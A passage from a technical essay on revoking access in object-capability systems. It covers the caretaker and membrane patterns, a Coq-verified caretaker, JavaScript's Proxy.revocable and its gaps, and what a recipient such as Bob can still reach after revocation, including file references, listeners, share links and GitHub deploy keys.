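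Miller and Shapiro recommend that she assume a possible adversary will do anything the graph allows, but they say she can rely on the behavior of objects she understands. The caretaker is short enough for her to read and understand completely.

Alice also depends on the programming language to keep Bob away from the `target` variable. E prevents programs from inventing references or looking inside other objects. C++ doesn't, because it lets a program turn any number into a pointer, so Bob could try to reach Carol by guessing her memory address. Miller and Shapiro also exclude Java and Smalltalk, because their objects can communicate through shared variables that aren't part of the reference graph.

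Other people can protect themselves without trusting Alice's caretaker. In one of Miller and Shapiro's examples, a customer named Cassie gives a program called Q access to an object that passes numbers in one direction only. Q uses a caretaker to give one of its components, which may contain bugs, revocable access to Cassie's object. Q needs the caretaker to cut the component off. Cassie doesn't need to know about the caretaker, because she relies only on her own object, which still passes numbers in only one direction whatever happens on Q's side.

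### A machine-checked proof

In 2003, Miller and Shapiro knew of no formal analysis that dealt with permissions and program behavior together. Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, later used an automated tool to look for flaws in several capability patterns. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, proved that a version of the caretaker meets a precise specification, and checked all their proofs with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

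Their caretaker controls access to any number of functions and can be switched on and off repeatedly:

```
makeCaretaker():  create a lock, and set enabled to false
wrap(f):          make a function that takes an input x,
                  waits for the lock, and runs f(x)
                  only if enabled is true
enable():         wait for the lock, then set enabled to true
disable():        wait for the lock, then set enabled to false
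```

The lock prevents these operations from overlapping. If the program disables the caretaker, every function wrapped in it stops working at once.

Swasey and colleagues had a slightly different purpose from Alice's. A program may need to keep some condition true whenever untrusted code has access to its data, but break it briefly while making changes. For example, suppose untrusted code must only ever see an even number. The program can disable the caretaker, make the number odd, make it even again, and then re-enable the caretaker.

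The specification calls this condition R. It also uses the idea of a *low* value, which is one that the program can safely share because no code can use it to get a direct reference to private data. In the notation below, {P} *e* {Q} means roughly that if P is true before *e* runs, then Q is true if and when *e* finishes. To wrap a function *f*, the programmer first has to prove this for every value *v*:

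{*v* is low, and R} *f*(*v*) {the result is low, and R}

In other words, if untrusted code calls *f* with a value of its own choosing, *f* must leave R true and must not reveal anything private. Given that proof, the wrapped function is itself low, so the program can hand it to anyone. The switch obeys two further rules:

{disabled, and R} enable() {enabled}

{enabled} disable() {disabled, and R}

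The program must make R true before it enables the caretaker. When it disables the caretaker, it can assume R is true at that point and may then make it false. Swasey and colleagues note that locks are specified in a very similar way.

They combine these rules with a general theorem called *robust safety*. Under this theorem, if a verified program shares only low values, untrusted code cannot make the program's internal checks fail. They apply it to a small program that stores a number, initially 0, and gives untrusted code three functions. The first reads the number and checks that it is even. The second writes a new number but gets stuck if the number is odd. The third disables the caretaker, sets the number to 1 and then back to 0, and enables the caretaker again. By the theorem, untrusted code will never read an odd number, no matter how it uses the functions.

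This is strong evidence that the pattern is sound, but it isn't a proof about E's caretaker. Swasey and colleagues used a small language of their own, and their caretaker wraps functions instead of forwarding arbitrary messages. The guarantee also depends on what is behind the caretaker, because the programmer has to prove that each wrapped function reveals nothing private. Miller and Shapiro mention the similar requirement that Carol not give out direct references to herself, but only in a footnote. The proof concerns safety and doesn't guarantee that Bob will get an answer, and a call to a disabled function gets stuck.

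### Is revocation a form of attenuation?

In 2026, capability programmers were still discussing what kind of thing revocation is. In *Delegation technologies*, posted that February, Karp (2026) asked the cap-talk mailing list to suggest technologies for a standards group working on delegation to AI agents. The group's requirements included six properties of sharing identified by Marc Stiegler, including that sharing is dynamic and that it can be *attenuated*, meaning people can share less access than they have. Karp had added revocation as a seventh.

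Matt Rice replied that the original list already covered revocation. Attenuation can reduce read-write access to read-only access, and reducing it further leaves no access at all. People usually attenuate a capability before sharing it, whereas revocation happens afterwards, so Rice regarded revocation as a dynamic form of attenuation.

Karp disagreed because the mechanisms are different. Alice has to communicate with Bob to delegate access, but not to revoke it. Karp also could not think of a system that let people attenuate a capability they had already granted. Redell's designs did that, and so does a caretaker with a list of permitted messages that Alice can shorten. If she removes the messages one at a time, the last removal is a revocation, which supports Rice's view.

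Chris Hibbert based the objection on experience with several object-capability systems in which attenuation was trivial but revocation took some work, and different parts of the same system implemented revocation differently or not at all. Read-only access takes one wrapper, while revocable access needs two objects and a way for the grantor to keep one and pass on the other. In a strictly typed language, the wrapper must also be accepted wherever the original object was, which may require help from the original's author.

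Miller sided with Rice and called revocation "temporal attenuation", since Bob has all of Carol's authority until Alice shuts it off. Miller and Rice described what Bob can do over time, while Karp and Hibbert described what somebody has to build. The two descriptions are compatible, but accepting Rice's doesn't mean that a system with attenuation will have revocation ready to use.

Rice's larger worry was that people would stop thinking about revocation if the system provided it. For instance, Alice might try to revoke Bob's access and find that her network connection had failed. Rice suggested a dead man's switch, an idea from Miller's thesis, in which Bob's access ends automatically unless Alice keeps renewing it, perhaps every hour. Karp thought this was a good backup, but Alice might need to cut Bob off before the hour was over. Karp also wanted revocation on the list because, without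 it, some readers might believe the old criticism that capabilities can't be revoked.

The thread also discussed whether Bob can find out that his access is revocable. Karp suggested that Bob could compare his reference with one he knows is for Carol, but this works only if he already has such a reference. A "not revocable" label wouldn't settle the matter. Miller pointed out that when Alice gives Bob revocable access to Carol, she also gives him *irrevocable* access to the caretaker, so the label could be true of the caretaker without showing whether his access to Carol is revocable.

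Caretakers are the only way to revoke access in object-capability programs, according to Karp, but some other capability systems have alternatives. If a capability is a signed certificate, for example, the owner can tell the resource to stop accepting it, without having decided in advance to make it revocable. Karp (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*, considered caretakers an option in every type of capability system but saw a particular difficulty with AI agents. Agents plan as they go, so nobody knows beforehand which caretakers they will need. Karp added that an agent might be able to write them itself.

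## The caretaker in JavaScript

JavaScript programmers can write a caretaker by hand from closures, much as in E, or create one in a single line with the built-in function `Proxy.revocable`, which works for any object. But if used in the obvious way, `Proxy.revocable` lets a recipient keep calling some of Carol's methods after Alice revokes access.

### Writing one by hand

Suppose Carol is a document with two methods:

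```js
let text = "draft";
const carol = {
  read:  () => text,
  write: (newText) => { text = newText; }
};
```

Alice can wrap each method in a closure:

```js
function makeDocumentCaretaker(target) {
  const caretaker = Object.freeze({
    read:  () => target.read(),
    write: (newText) => target.write(newText)
  });
  const revoke = () => { target = null; };
  return { caretaker, revoke };
}
```

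As in E, the caretaker and the revoker share the variable `target`. After Alice calls `revoke()`, `target` is null, so calling either of the caretaker's methods throws a `TypeError`. `Object.freeze` prevents anyone from changing those methods. Without it, Bob could replace `read` with his own function, which everyone else sharing the caretaker would then call.

In *From E To ECMAScript And Back Again*, Miller gives a shorter version for a single function, with one wrapper that passes on whatever arguments it receives. An object takes more work because the programmer has to list its methods, and a caretaker written for documents won't work for printers. In *Proxies*, Van Cutsem and Miller (2010) proposed a new language feature that would let one caretaker work for every kind of object. An advantage of listing the methods, however, is that if someone later adds a `delete` method to Carol, Bob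 can't use it unless Alice also adds it to the caretaker.

### The built-in version

A JavaScript *proxy* is an object that stands in for another object, its target. The programmer supplies a *handler*, an object containing functions called *traps*, each of which intercepts one kind of operation. E's matcher only handles messages, but JavaScript programs can also perform other operations on objects, such as reading, setting, deleting or listing their properties, and there are now 13 traps. If the handler has no trap for an operation, the proxy performs it on the target, so an empty handler forwards everything.

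Van Cutsem and Miller's generic caretaker checked a variable called `enabled` in every trap before forwarding the operation. To avoid writing the same check a dozen times, they made the handler itself a proxy, so that every operation went through a single trap. With `Proxy.revocable`, the language does the checking:

```js
const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(carol, {});
bob.foo(proxy);

proxy.read();    // "draft"
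revoke();
proxy.read();    // TypeError
```

The function returns the proxy and the revoker together in an ordinary object. Alice has to separate them, as the first line does, and give Bob only the proxy.

### What happens on revocation

Ecma International's *ECMAScript® 2024 Language Specification* (2024), the official definition of the language, gives each proxy two *internal slots*, which programs cannot read or write directly. These slots hold the proxy's target and handler, and `revoke()` sets both to null. Each operation that a trap could intercept first checks for revocation, so reading, setting or deleting a property of a revoked proxy throws a `TypeError` without running any of the handler's traps.

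The `typeof` operator still works on a revoked proxy, returning "function" if Carol was a function and "object" otherwise. JavaScript determines whether a proxy is callable when the proxy is created, and revocation doesn't change this. In TC39's *IsArray, IsCallable, IsConstructor, IsRegExp should all throw*, an entry in the standards committee's bug tracker, someone asked for all such tests to throw an error on a revoked proxy. The specification's editor changed the test for arrays but not the one for functions, because too many parts of the specification used the latter without allowing for an error. This doesn't harm Alice, since Bob could have found out what kind of object Carol was while he still had access.

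Alice can't undo the revocation. The first call to `revoke()` also erases the revoker's reference to the proxy, so a second call does nothing, and JavaScript has no function for restoring the target. She would have to make a new proxy and send it to Bob. To suspend his access temporarily, she needs a variable like `enabled`, as in E.

Revocation is permanent, but it may free some memory. JavaScript's garbage collector frees an object when the program can no longer reach it. According to *Proxy.revocable()*, a page on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, revocation makes the target eligible for collection even if Bob keeps the proxy, provided nothing else references the target.

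Memory was the reason for building revocation into the language. Bruant and Tobin-Hochstadt (2012), in *On revoking access to the target of a proxy*, discussed a problem with a new design for proxies. Under the earlier design, the handler held the reference to the target, and a revoker could clear it. The new design kept the target inside the proxy, where no program could clear it, so buggy or malicious code that kept a reference to a proxy also kept its target in memory. Bruant had recently seen a server program run out of memory and crash because a library kept references to large files.

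Tobin-Hochstadt suggested creating the proxy with a dummy target and emptying the dummy on revocation. But JavaScript allows an object to have properties that nobody can change or delete, and a proxy may report such a property only if its target really has it. If Bob used the proxy to add a permanent property containing an enormous string, the caretaker would have to copy the string to the dummy and could never remove it. Miller, who had not noticed the problem before, could not see how a library could get around it. Bruant offered three designs, and he and Van Cutsem preferred a separate constructor that returned a proxy and a revoke function, which would let ordinary proxies skip the check for revocation. `Proxy.revocable` follows that plan closely.

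### A method saved before revocation

Although `proxy.read()` looks like one operation, JavaScript performs it in two steps. It fetches the property `read`, which contains a function, and then calls the function. Bob can take the first step before Alice revokes his access and the second step afterwards:

```js
const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(carol, {});

const r = proxy.read;      // Bob saves two functions
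const w = proxy.write;
revoke();

proxy.read();              // TypeError
r();                       // "draft"
w("Bob's version");        // changes Carol's text
```

The handler is empty, so when Bob fetches `read`, the proxy returns the value of Carol's own property. Under Ecma International's rules for reading a property, the proxy checks for revocation at the start of the fetch, which Bob has already completed. `r` holds a direct reference to Carol's function, and calling it doesn't involve the proxy.

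Adding a check to the `get` trap would not help. Van Cutsem and Miller's generic caretaker had such a check but then returned `target[name]` unchanged, so Bob could have saved a method from it too. They warned that their caretaker did not wrap the objects that passed through it. Functions are objects in JavaScript, so the warning applies to every method Bob fetches.

Whether `r()` works depends on how Carol's author wrote `read`. If Carol kept her text in a property and `read` returned `this.text`, `r()` would not return Carol's text, because `this` refers to the object on which a method is called, and Bob's `r()` isn't a call on any object. Bob could supply the proxy as `this` by writing `r.call(proxy)`, but reading `text` from a revoked proxy throws a `TypeError`.

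Security-conscious programmers have good reason not to write Carol that way. Miller, in *Remaining Hazards And Mitigating Patterns Of Secure Mashups In EcmaScript 5*, calls `this` hazardous and gives the example of a counter that keeps its total in a property. Anyone with a reference to the counter can set the total to minus infinity. Miller recommends keeping the total in a variable that only the counter's methods can reach, which is how the document above keeps its text. Unfortunately, methods written this way don't need `this`, so they still work when Bob calls them as plain functions.

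The caretaker in E does not have this problem because E does not fetch a method separately from calling it. The matcher receives a message's name and arguments together, so Bob can save only his reference to the caretaker. `__noSuchMethod__` in Firefox's JavaScript engine worked in much the same way. Van Cutsem and Miller rejected that approach because the trap was an ordinary method of the object, so a program could call it by accident or use its name for something else. Intercepting the other operations would have required reserving more names.

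The handwritten caretaker is also safe. When Bob fetches `caretaker.read`, he gets the closure that Alice wrapped around Carol's method, and it looks at `target` every time he calls it. A proxy can do the same for any method if its trap returns a wrapper:

```js
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  const live = () => {
    if (target === null) throw new TypeError("revoked");
    return target;
  };
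  const caretaker = new Proxy({}, {
    get(standIn, name) {
      const value = live()[name];
      if (typeof value !== "function") return value;
      return (...args) => live()[name](...args);
    }
  });
  return { caretaker, revoke: () => { target = null; } };
}
```

If Bob now saves `caretaker.read`, he gets a small function that stores the name "read" and looks up Carol each time he calls it. After revocation, `live()` throws an error, so the call doesn't reach Carol. Van Cutsem and Miller used a similar wrapper that checked the switch on every call in their code for a membrane (a forwarder that also wraps whatever passes through it).

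The proxy's official target is an empty object, `{}`, because of the rule about permanent properties. If Carol's author had frozen her, as Miller advises, all her properties would be permanent. A proxy with Carol as its target would then have to return her real `read` function, and returning a wrapper would cause a `TypeError`. The empty stand-in has no properties of its own, so it avoids this conflict. If Carol were a function, the stand-in would have to be a function too, or Bob couldn't call the proxy.

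`makeCaretaker` handles only reading properties and calling methods. If Bob sets `caretaker.title`, the new value goes to the stand-in and never reaches Carol. A complete version would need traps for the other operations.

### Where a proxy differs from its target

A proxy is a separate object, so `proxy === carol` is false. Van Cutsem and Miller deliberately gave proxies no way to intercept this comparison. Programmers rely on it to give the same answer every time, and comparing two objects should not give either of them access to the other. Bob can therefore detect a caretaker with the comparison Karp suggested. The failed comparison can also cause errors in non-malicious code. If an editor keeps a list of open documents and Bob asks it to close `proxy`, the editor will not find that object in the list.

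Another difference of this kind is that the caretaker from `makeCaretaker` creates a new wrapper function every time a method is fetched, so `caretaker.read === caretaker.read` is false. To make the comparison true, the caretaker would have to store the wrapper for each method and reuse it.

A plain proxy may also fail with some of JavaScript's own objects. A `Map`, for example, is a built-in table of keys and values:

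```js
const { proxy } = Proxy.revocable(new Map(), {});

proxy.size;            // TypeError, though nobody has revoked anything
proxy.set("a", 1);     // TypeError
```

The map keeps its entries in an internal slot. When Bob calls `proxy.set`, the method runs with the proxy as `this` and fails because the proxy doesn't have that slot. *Private fields*, which only code inside an object's class can use, cause the same problem. MDN's *Proxy* gives the example of a class that stores a secret in a private field and has a property that returns the secret with its digits blacked out. Reading that property works on the original object but throws a `TypeError` through a proxy with an empty handler.

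MDN's remedy is a wrapper that calls the method with the original object as `this`. `makeCaretaker` already does this, since `live()[name](...args)` is a call on Carol herself. But the remedy creates a new way around the caretaker, because a map's `set` method returns the map so that programmers can write several calls in a row:

```js
const { caretaker, revoke } = makeCaretaker(new Map());

const m = caretaker.set("a", 1);   // m is the real Map
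revoke();
m.get("a");                        // 1
```

Van Cutsem and Miller had warned about methods that return `this`. To stop this particular leak, the wrapper can compare each result with the target and return the caretaker in its place:

```js
return (...args) => {
  const t = live();
  const result = t[name](...args);
  return result === t ? caretaker : result;
};
```

This catches Carol only when a method returns her directly, not when it returns a list containing her or another object that gives access to her.

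Changing `this` also affects logging. In *Pitfalls of Proxy*, senocular shows that when one method calls another on the same object, the second call no longer goes through the proxy. A caretaker that logged Bob's requests would record the method he called, but not any others it called. That is probably what Alice wants if the log is meant to show what Bob asked for, but it would be misleading as a record of everything Carol did.

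MDN's version of the wrapper has a more serious weakness if Bob's code is hostile. It passes Carol as the first argument to `apply`, a built-in method that all functions share. Any program can replace a built-in method in ordinary JavaScript, so Bob could substitute an `apply` that saves its first argument, and his next call through the proxy would give him a direct reference to Carol. `makeCaretaker` doesn't call `apply`, but if Bob's code ran first, it could replace `Proxy.revocable` and collect every target that Alice passed to it. A caretaker needs some protection against such replacements if the recipient's code runs in the same environment and might be malicious. Miller's slides on E and ECMAScript describe SES, a secure form of JavaScript that freezes the shared built-in objects.

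### Revoking many proxies at once

Each call to `Proxy.revocable` creates a new revoke function, which only clears two slots on its proxy. The grantor has to keep this function for as long as revocation might be necessary. This is easy for one document, but a web page may consist of thousands of objects. A program that puts a proxy in front of each one has to keep thousands of revoke functions, track which proxies they belong to, and call them one by one to cut off access.

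Vincent (2022), in *Mass Proxy Revocation*, proposed a shared signal. A program would create the signal first and attach it to as many proxies as it liked:

```js
const signal = Proxy.createSignal();
const p1 = new Proxy(carol, {}, { signal });
const p2 = new Proxy(printer, {}, { signal });

Proxy.finalizeSignal(signal);      // revokes p1 and p2
```

The program would not need individual revoke functions, so it would allocate less memory. As Vincent explained in slides for the standards committee, each proxy would have a slot pointing to its signal, and the garbage collector could treat any proxy with a finalized signal as dead and clear its other slots.

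Programs can already disable many proxies at once by having all their handlers check the same variable. Van Cutsem and Miller's membrane did this in 2010, but its handlers kept their references to the targets, so disabling it didn't free any memory. A program can also release the targets if it keeps them all in one `WeakMap`, a table that doesn't prevent the garbage collector from freeing its keys. Each handler looks up its target there, using the proxy's stand-in as the key. Discarding the table then disables all the proxies and releases the targets, much as Redell's central map let the system revoke many copies by changing one entry. Vincent acknowledged that custom handlers could do some of this, but wanted the JavaScript engine to manage it, partly because membranes are so hard to write correctly.

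The committee accepted the proposal at Stage 1 on December 1, 2022, with Miller as one of its two sponsors. At this early stage, the committee agrees to look into a problem without committing to a solution. The proposal has not advanced since then, and its text has not changed. In 2026, MDN still listed `revocable` as the only static method on `Proxy`, so neither `createSignal` nor `finalizeSignal` is part of the language.

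## What the recipient keeps after revocation

Suppose Alice keeps a project's documents in a shared folder and wants Bob to work on them for a month. She makes a caretaker for the folder and gives it to him:

```
folder2, folder2Revoker = makeCaretaker(folder)
bob.foo(folder2)
```

The folder is an object that accepts these messages:

- `read(name)` gives back the text of a document, and `write(name, text)` replaces it.
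- `open(name)` gives back a file object, which has its own `read` and `write`.
- `add(name, file)` puts a file object into the folder.
- `onChange(listener)` asks the folder to send a message to the object `listener` whenever a document changes.
- `share(name)` creates a web link through which anyone can read the document.

At the end of the month Alice sends `folder2Revoker.revoke()`, and every message that Bob sends to `folder2` after that fails. Revocation stops future messages through this one forwarder and does nothing else. What Bob still has depends on what he did during the month and on how the folder works. (Requests that were still running when Alice used the revoker raise separate questions.)

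### Dave's copy, and relaying

During the month, Bob gives `folder2` to Dave. Dave loses access when Bob does, because both hold the same caretaker.

Bob could also have helped Dave without giving him a reference. Dave asks for the budget, and Bob sends `folder2.read("budget")` and passes on the answer. Dave then has the authority to read the folder without permission to use either the folder or the caretaker, like the reader of `/etc/passwd` in Miller and Shapiro's example. If the caretaker keeps a log, Dave's request appears as one of Bob's. The uncopyable capabilities that Redell rejected would not have kept Dave out, even if they had been convenient to use, because Bob never copies a reference.

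When Alice revokes Bob's access, Bob can no longer relay requests for Dave, because Bob's requests no longer reach the folder. But if Alice gave Dave his own caretaker and hasn't revoked it, Dave can read documents for Bob. Bob's authority over the folder ends only if nobody who still has access is willing to help him.

### Text Bob has read

The message `folder2.read("budget")` gives Bob a string of characters, which he keeps in his own memory and can still read after revocation. For this reason, Miller and Shapiro treat data differently from other objects. In their model, access to data depends on knowledge rather than permission. Anyone who can work out a number can have it, whether it is 3 or somebody's private key. In a code comment for a membrane, Miller describes data as providing "only irrevocable knowledge". Revocation likewise doesn't remove text that is already in a language model's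 context.

Bob keeps the budget as it was when he last read it, but he won't see later changes. Revocation therefore takes away most of a document's value to him if it changes every day, but very little if it is a list of customers.

A document can also contain passwords that give access to other things. If Bob has read the password for the project's bank account, he can still use it after Alice revokes his access to the folder, so she has to change it. A log of what Bob read would at least show her which passwords to change. She could instead have limited what he learned by sharing the folder through a caretaker that blocks certain documents, or one that returns only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a customer has paid an invoice.

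### Changes Bob has made

Redell's rule was that it shouldn't matter whether a grantor reduces a capability before or after copying it. He qualified this by writing that "revocation cannot be expected to undo any intervening exercise of the affected capabilities". The rule covers privileges, but not the state of the objects they protect.

For example, Alice could give Bob read-only access to the folder from the start, or she could let him read and write for a month and then revoke his write access. Bob ends up with the same privileges either way, but in the second case he may already have deleted part of the budget.

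Alice needs an earlier version to recover the budget. If the folder doesn't keep old versions, her caretaker could save the existing text before it forwards each `write`. She could also have let Bob add to documents without replacing the existing text.

Some changes the recipient made before revocation can still have effects afterward. Suppose the folder contains a script that Alice's computer runs every night, and Bob has added a line that emails him the latest budget. The script uses Alice's access, so it keeps sending him the budget after she has switched off `folder2`. Restoring an old budget would not stop the emails. Alice would have to find the altered script, which is much easier if the caretaker has logged Bob's writes.

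### Files the folder returned

Bob can also ask for a file object and save it:

```
report = folder2.open("report")
```

When Bob calls `folder2.open("report")`, the caretaker forwards the call to the folder and returns the file object unchanged, so Bob gets a direct reference to the file. After revocation, `folder2.open("report")` fails, but `report.read()` still works. Unlike a saved copy of the text, it gives Bob the latest version, and he can still change the file with `report.write(...)`. Saved methods in JavaScript cause the same problem, as do Unix file descriptors opened before a change of permissions.

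*safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with a version of this problem in a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) written in Rust. Rust programs often share objects using two kinds of pointer. A strong pointer, `Arc`, keeps an object alive as long as anyone holds the pointer. A `Weak` pointer doesn't, and a program has to upgrade it to a strong one before using the object.

An owner can't reliably revoke access by giving recipients weak pointers and later dropping its own strong pointer. A recipient can upgrade its weak pointer beforehand and keep the resulting strong pointer indefinitely. The pointers also don't record who passed access to whom, so if A shares an object with B and B shares it with C, B can't revoke C's access.

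In safeL4, programs receive a wrapper containing a weak pointer that only the kernel can use. For each request, a kernel function upgrades it to a strong pointer and calls the object, so the kernel controls how long that strong pointer lasts. The kernel also keeps a tree, much like Redell's family tree, that records which capabilities came from which and holds the strong pointers. When A revokes a capability, the kernel removes its entry from the tree, and the recipient's next attempt to upgrade its weak pointer fails.

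Xu and colleagues use this design for kernel objects such as memory regions and interrupts. File systems run as services outside the kernel, so whoever implements a shared folder would probably still have to take similar care with the files it returns.

Directories can have this problem even without a forwarder. *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* (2012) describes a system in which changing a directory's permissions prevents users from getting new capabilities from it, but those it has already given out remain valid. One remedy is to put a version number in each capability. When the service that provides the object increases the number, older capabilities stop working. With a separate number for each group of users, the service can cut off one group without affecting the others.

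This wouldn't require Alice to find Bob's file objects, but it might require someone else's help. In that system, an intermediary must ask the provider of the original object to change the number in order to revoke access. The alternative is an expiry time, so users must be prepared for a capability to stop working at any moment.

Capsicum, a security system for FreeBSD, uses file descriptors as capabilities, but they are harder to wrap than ordinary objects. In *Capsicum revocable (proxy) file descriptors*, Oliveira (2025) told a FreeBSD mailing list that the standard way of making a capability revocable doesn't quite work there, and asked how other developers would design a new kind of descriptor that only forwards requests. Without such a descriptor, the folder could keep the real one and read and write for Bob.

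### A folder that gives itself away

Suppose each file object also has a `parent` operation, which gives back the folder that contains the file. Programmers often include something like this for convenience. Bob can write:

```
realFolder = folder2.open("report").parent()
```

He now has a direct reference to the whole folder, and Alice's revoker has no effect on it.

The folder violates the assumption in Miller and Shapiro's footnote that Carol does not give out references to herself, although the folder's programmer meant no harm. The JavaScript remedy of checking each result for the target would not catch this leak, because Bob calls `parent()` directly on the file object and the result never passes through the caretaker.

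The footnote's condition is also weaker than what Alice probably wants. A folder without a `parent` operation never gives out a reference to itself, but it can still give Bob direct access to every file inside it. If Alice intended to revoke access to the files as well as the folder, she has to check what each operation returns, what the operations of those objects return, and so on. This is manageable for five operations, but not for a large program that somebody else wrote and may change.

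### Listeners and other objects Bob sent in

References can leak in the other direction too. Early in the month Bob asks for notifications:

```
folder2.onChange(listener)
```

The caretaker passes the arguments on unchanged, so the folder now has a direct reference to Bob's `listener`. When someone edits a document, the folder sends `listener` a message without going through `folder2`, so the messages continue after Alice revokes `folder2`. Bob still learns which documents have changed and when. If each message includes the file object, he also gets a direct reference to the document, which may not have existed when Alice revoked `folder2`.

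Bob could leave behind other objects besides a listener. For example, he could write an object that behaves like a file and put it in the folder with `folder2.add("minutes", bobsFile)`. After the next meeting, Alice opens "minutes" and types in her notes. Although she has revoked Bob's access to her folder, her computer sends the notes to `bobsFile`, which Bob controls.

Alice could clear the folder's list of listeners if the folder has an operation for that, and she could remove "minutes" if she knew what it was. Or the folder could accept only text from Bob and create the file objects itself. The caretaker can't do this sort of thing without knowing what each argument is for.

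### What a membrane adds

A membrane is the general remedy for references that leak in either direction. Any reference that passes through it, as an argument or an answer, gets a caretaker of its own, and one switch controls all the caretakers. In simplified notation, Miller's version works like this:

```
makeMembrane(target):

    enabled = true

    wrap(x):
        if x is data, give back x itself
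        otherwise give back a new caretaker:
            on any message (verb, arguments),
                if enabled is false, report an error
                wrap each argument
                send the message to x
                wrap the answer and give it back

    gate:  on the message disable(), set enabled to false

    give back wrap(target) and the gate
```

Alice calls `makeMembrane(folder)`, gives Bob the first result, `folder3`, and keeps the gate. When Bob sends `folder3.open("report")`, he gets a caretaker for the file. If he asks that caretaker for its `parent`, he gets a caretaker for the folder. When he registers a listener, the folder receives a caretaker for the listener, and Bob receives a caretaker for any file object the folder sends in a notification. All of these caretakers check `enabled`, so they all stop working when Alice uses the gate.

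With a simple caretaker, Alice has to rely on the folder not to leak references. Miller says that a membrane separates Bob and Carol even if both try to stay connected. In *What is a membrane?*, ezyang traced the idea to a figure in Miller's 2006 thesis. Miller replied in the comments that only the name was new, and credited the idea to a 1989 report by Susan Rajunas on KeySAFE, a security design for the operating system KeyKOS.

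Revoking a membrane stops calls in both directions. According to *Capnp.Rpc.Revoke*, which documents a Haskell library for making revocable capabilities, any call that crosses a revoked membrane returns an error, and the user loses access to everything reached through the original capability. Alice can also lose access. If Bob put `bobsFile` in the folder through a membrane, she can't open "minutes" after using the gate, so she should copy the text first if she wants to keep it. To let Bob keep one of the files he opened, she has to give him separate access to it.

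Most practical membranes also *unwrap* references, which Miller's short version does not do. As ezyang explains, a reference loses its wrapper when it returns to the side it came from. Suppose Bob gets a caretaker for the report from the folder and later sends the caretaker back in a request to delete the report. Miller's version puts a second caretaker around the first, so the folder may not recognise its own file. A membrane that unwraps references gives the folder the original file object.

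Sandstorm (2015) described a consequence of this in comments on the membrane code for Cap'n Proto, a system that lets programs call one another's objects. If Bob gets a capability from Carol and sends it back to her, Carol receives the original, and revoking Bob's access does not affect it. Bob can therefore create lasting connections between objects on Carol's side. Sandstorm considered this the right behaviour in most cases, because programs often need to recognise a capability they gave out earlier.

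The connection may still be useful to Bob. For example, Alice's folder might contain a subfolder that anyone can read, with a `mirror` operation that keeps an up-to-date copy of a file. If Bob calls `mirror` with his reference to the report, the membrane unwraps the reference, so the subfolder gets the real report and keeps copying it after Alice uses the gate. Bob can then read the copy like anyone else. With Miller's version, the subfolder would get only a caretaker, and the copying would stop.

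Membranes are also easy to get wrong. In Cap'n Proto, a programmer writes a policy that examines each call and can let it proceed, block it, or redirect it to another object. The policy returns null to let the call proceed. Sandstorm warned that returning the target instead breaks the membrane. The call still reaches the target, but it goes there directly, and the membrane doesn't wrap any new capabilities that pass between the two sides.

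### Share links and keys

A membrane wraps objects but lets text through, and a share link is text:

```
link = folder3.share("report")
```

Bob receives a web address. When he opens it in a browser, a web server checks the address and sends him the report. The request never goes through the membrane, so Alice's gate doesn't stop it. The address is data in the programming language, but it gives Bob the same sort of access as a reference. Anyone he sends it to has that access too.

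What the recipient keeps after revocation depends heavily on the service. On GitHub, which hosts software projects, a program usually acts for a user by presenting a *token*, a secret string that the user can revoke. With the right permissions, the program can use its token to create an SSH key, a separate credential for reaching the user's code. Users can authorise applications through OAuth, a standard for giving applications limited access to an account. GitHub's *Enhanced OAuth security for SSH keys* announced that if an application authorised this way creates an SSH key, GitHub will delete the key when the user revokes the application's access.

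The rules are less uniform for *deploy keys*, which are SSH keys for a single project. According to GitHub's *deploy keys* documentation, revoking an OAuth application's token deletes any deploy key created with it. Deleting a personal access token, which users create for themselves, also deletes any deploy key created with it, but regenerating the token leaves the key in place. So if a thief uses a stolen personal token to create a deploy key, regenerating the token does not remove the thief's access.

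Revoking a user's token for a GitHub App, a different kind of application, also leaves the deploy key in place. These tokens expire after eight hours by default, but GitHub classes deploy keys as long-lived in its guide to credentials. An application that has access for one afternoon could therefore leave behind a key that works until somebody deletes it. The guide also describes an emergency operation that lets some large customers delete all their users' tokens and keys at once, but it doesn't affect deploy keys.

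When an organisation's owner revokes a *fine-grained* personal access token, which is limited to particular projects and operations, any SSH keys created with it continue to work.

For Alice's folder, the simplest precaution is a caretaker that refuses to forward `share`. If Bob needs to create links, the caretaker could record each one, and the revoker could delete them all. The folder could also do this if it knew which links Bob had created, but messages in an object-capability system don't normally identify their sender. Links that expire after a day would limit the damage if Alice missed one.

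### Access from somebody else

Erin also uses the folder and has given Bob a direct reference to it. Alice's revoker does not affect this reference, which is the result Redell wanted when access came from two sources. Erin may have good reasons for wanting Bob to have access, and Alice has no general right to overrule her.

Alice may not know about Erin's reference. Bob might have received it before he met Alice, or Erin might keep the report in a second folder that Bob can also read. A membrane around Alice's folder would not help, because it controls only connections that began with her introduction.

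If Alice controls the documents, she can use Redell's shortcut of copying everything and destroying the originals. This disables Erin's reference, Bob's saved file object and the reference he obtained with `parent`. The old folder's listeners no longer receive anything, and its share links no longer lead to any documents. But Erin will need a new reference, and she could pass that to Bob too.

The table shows what happens in each case when Alice revokes a simple caretaker.

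| What Bob did or received | After revocation | Why | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave Dave a copy of `folder2` | Dave's access ends | Both copies use the same caretaker | Nothing more needed |
| Relayed requests for Dave | Relaying ends | Bob's own requests fail | Checking whether others could relay for Bob |
| Read some text | Bob keeps it | The text is in his memory | Sharing less; changing any passwords he read |
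| Changed documents | The changes remain | Revocation doesn't alter the folder's contents | Old versions; a log of writes |
| Saved a file object from `open` | Bob can still read and change the file | He has a direct reference to it | A membrane |
| Got the folder itself from `parent` | Bob can still use the whole folder | He has a direct reference to it | A membrane, or a folder without `parent` |
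| Registered a listener | Bob still gets notifications | The folder has a direct reference to the listener | A membrane, or clearing the list of listeners |
| Put his own file object in the folder | The folder and its users can still send it messages | They have direct references to it | A membrane, or accepting only text |
| Created a share link or key | It works unless the service deletes it | The service checks it without using the caretaker | Blocking `share`; deleting recorded links; expiry times |
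| Received a reference from Erin | Bob can still use the folder | The reference doesn't go through `folder2` | Asking Erin, or moving the documents to a new folder |

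## Requests in progress when access is revoked

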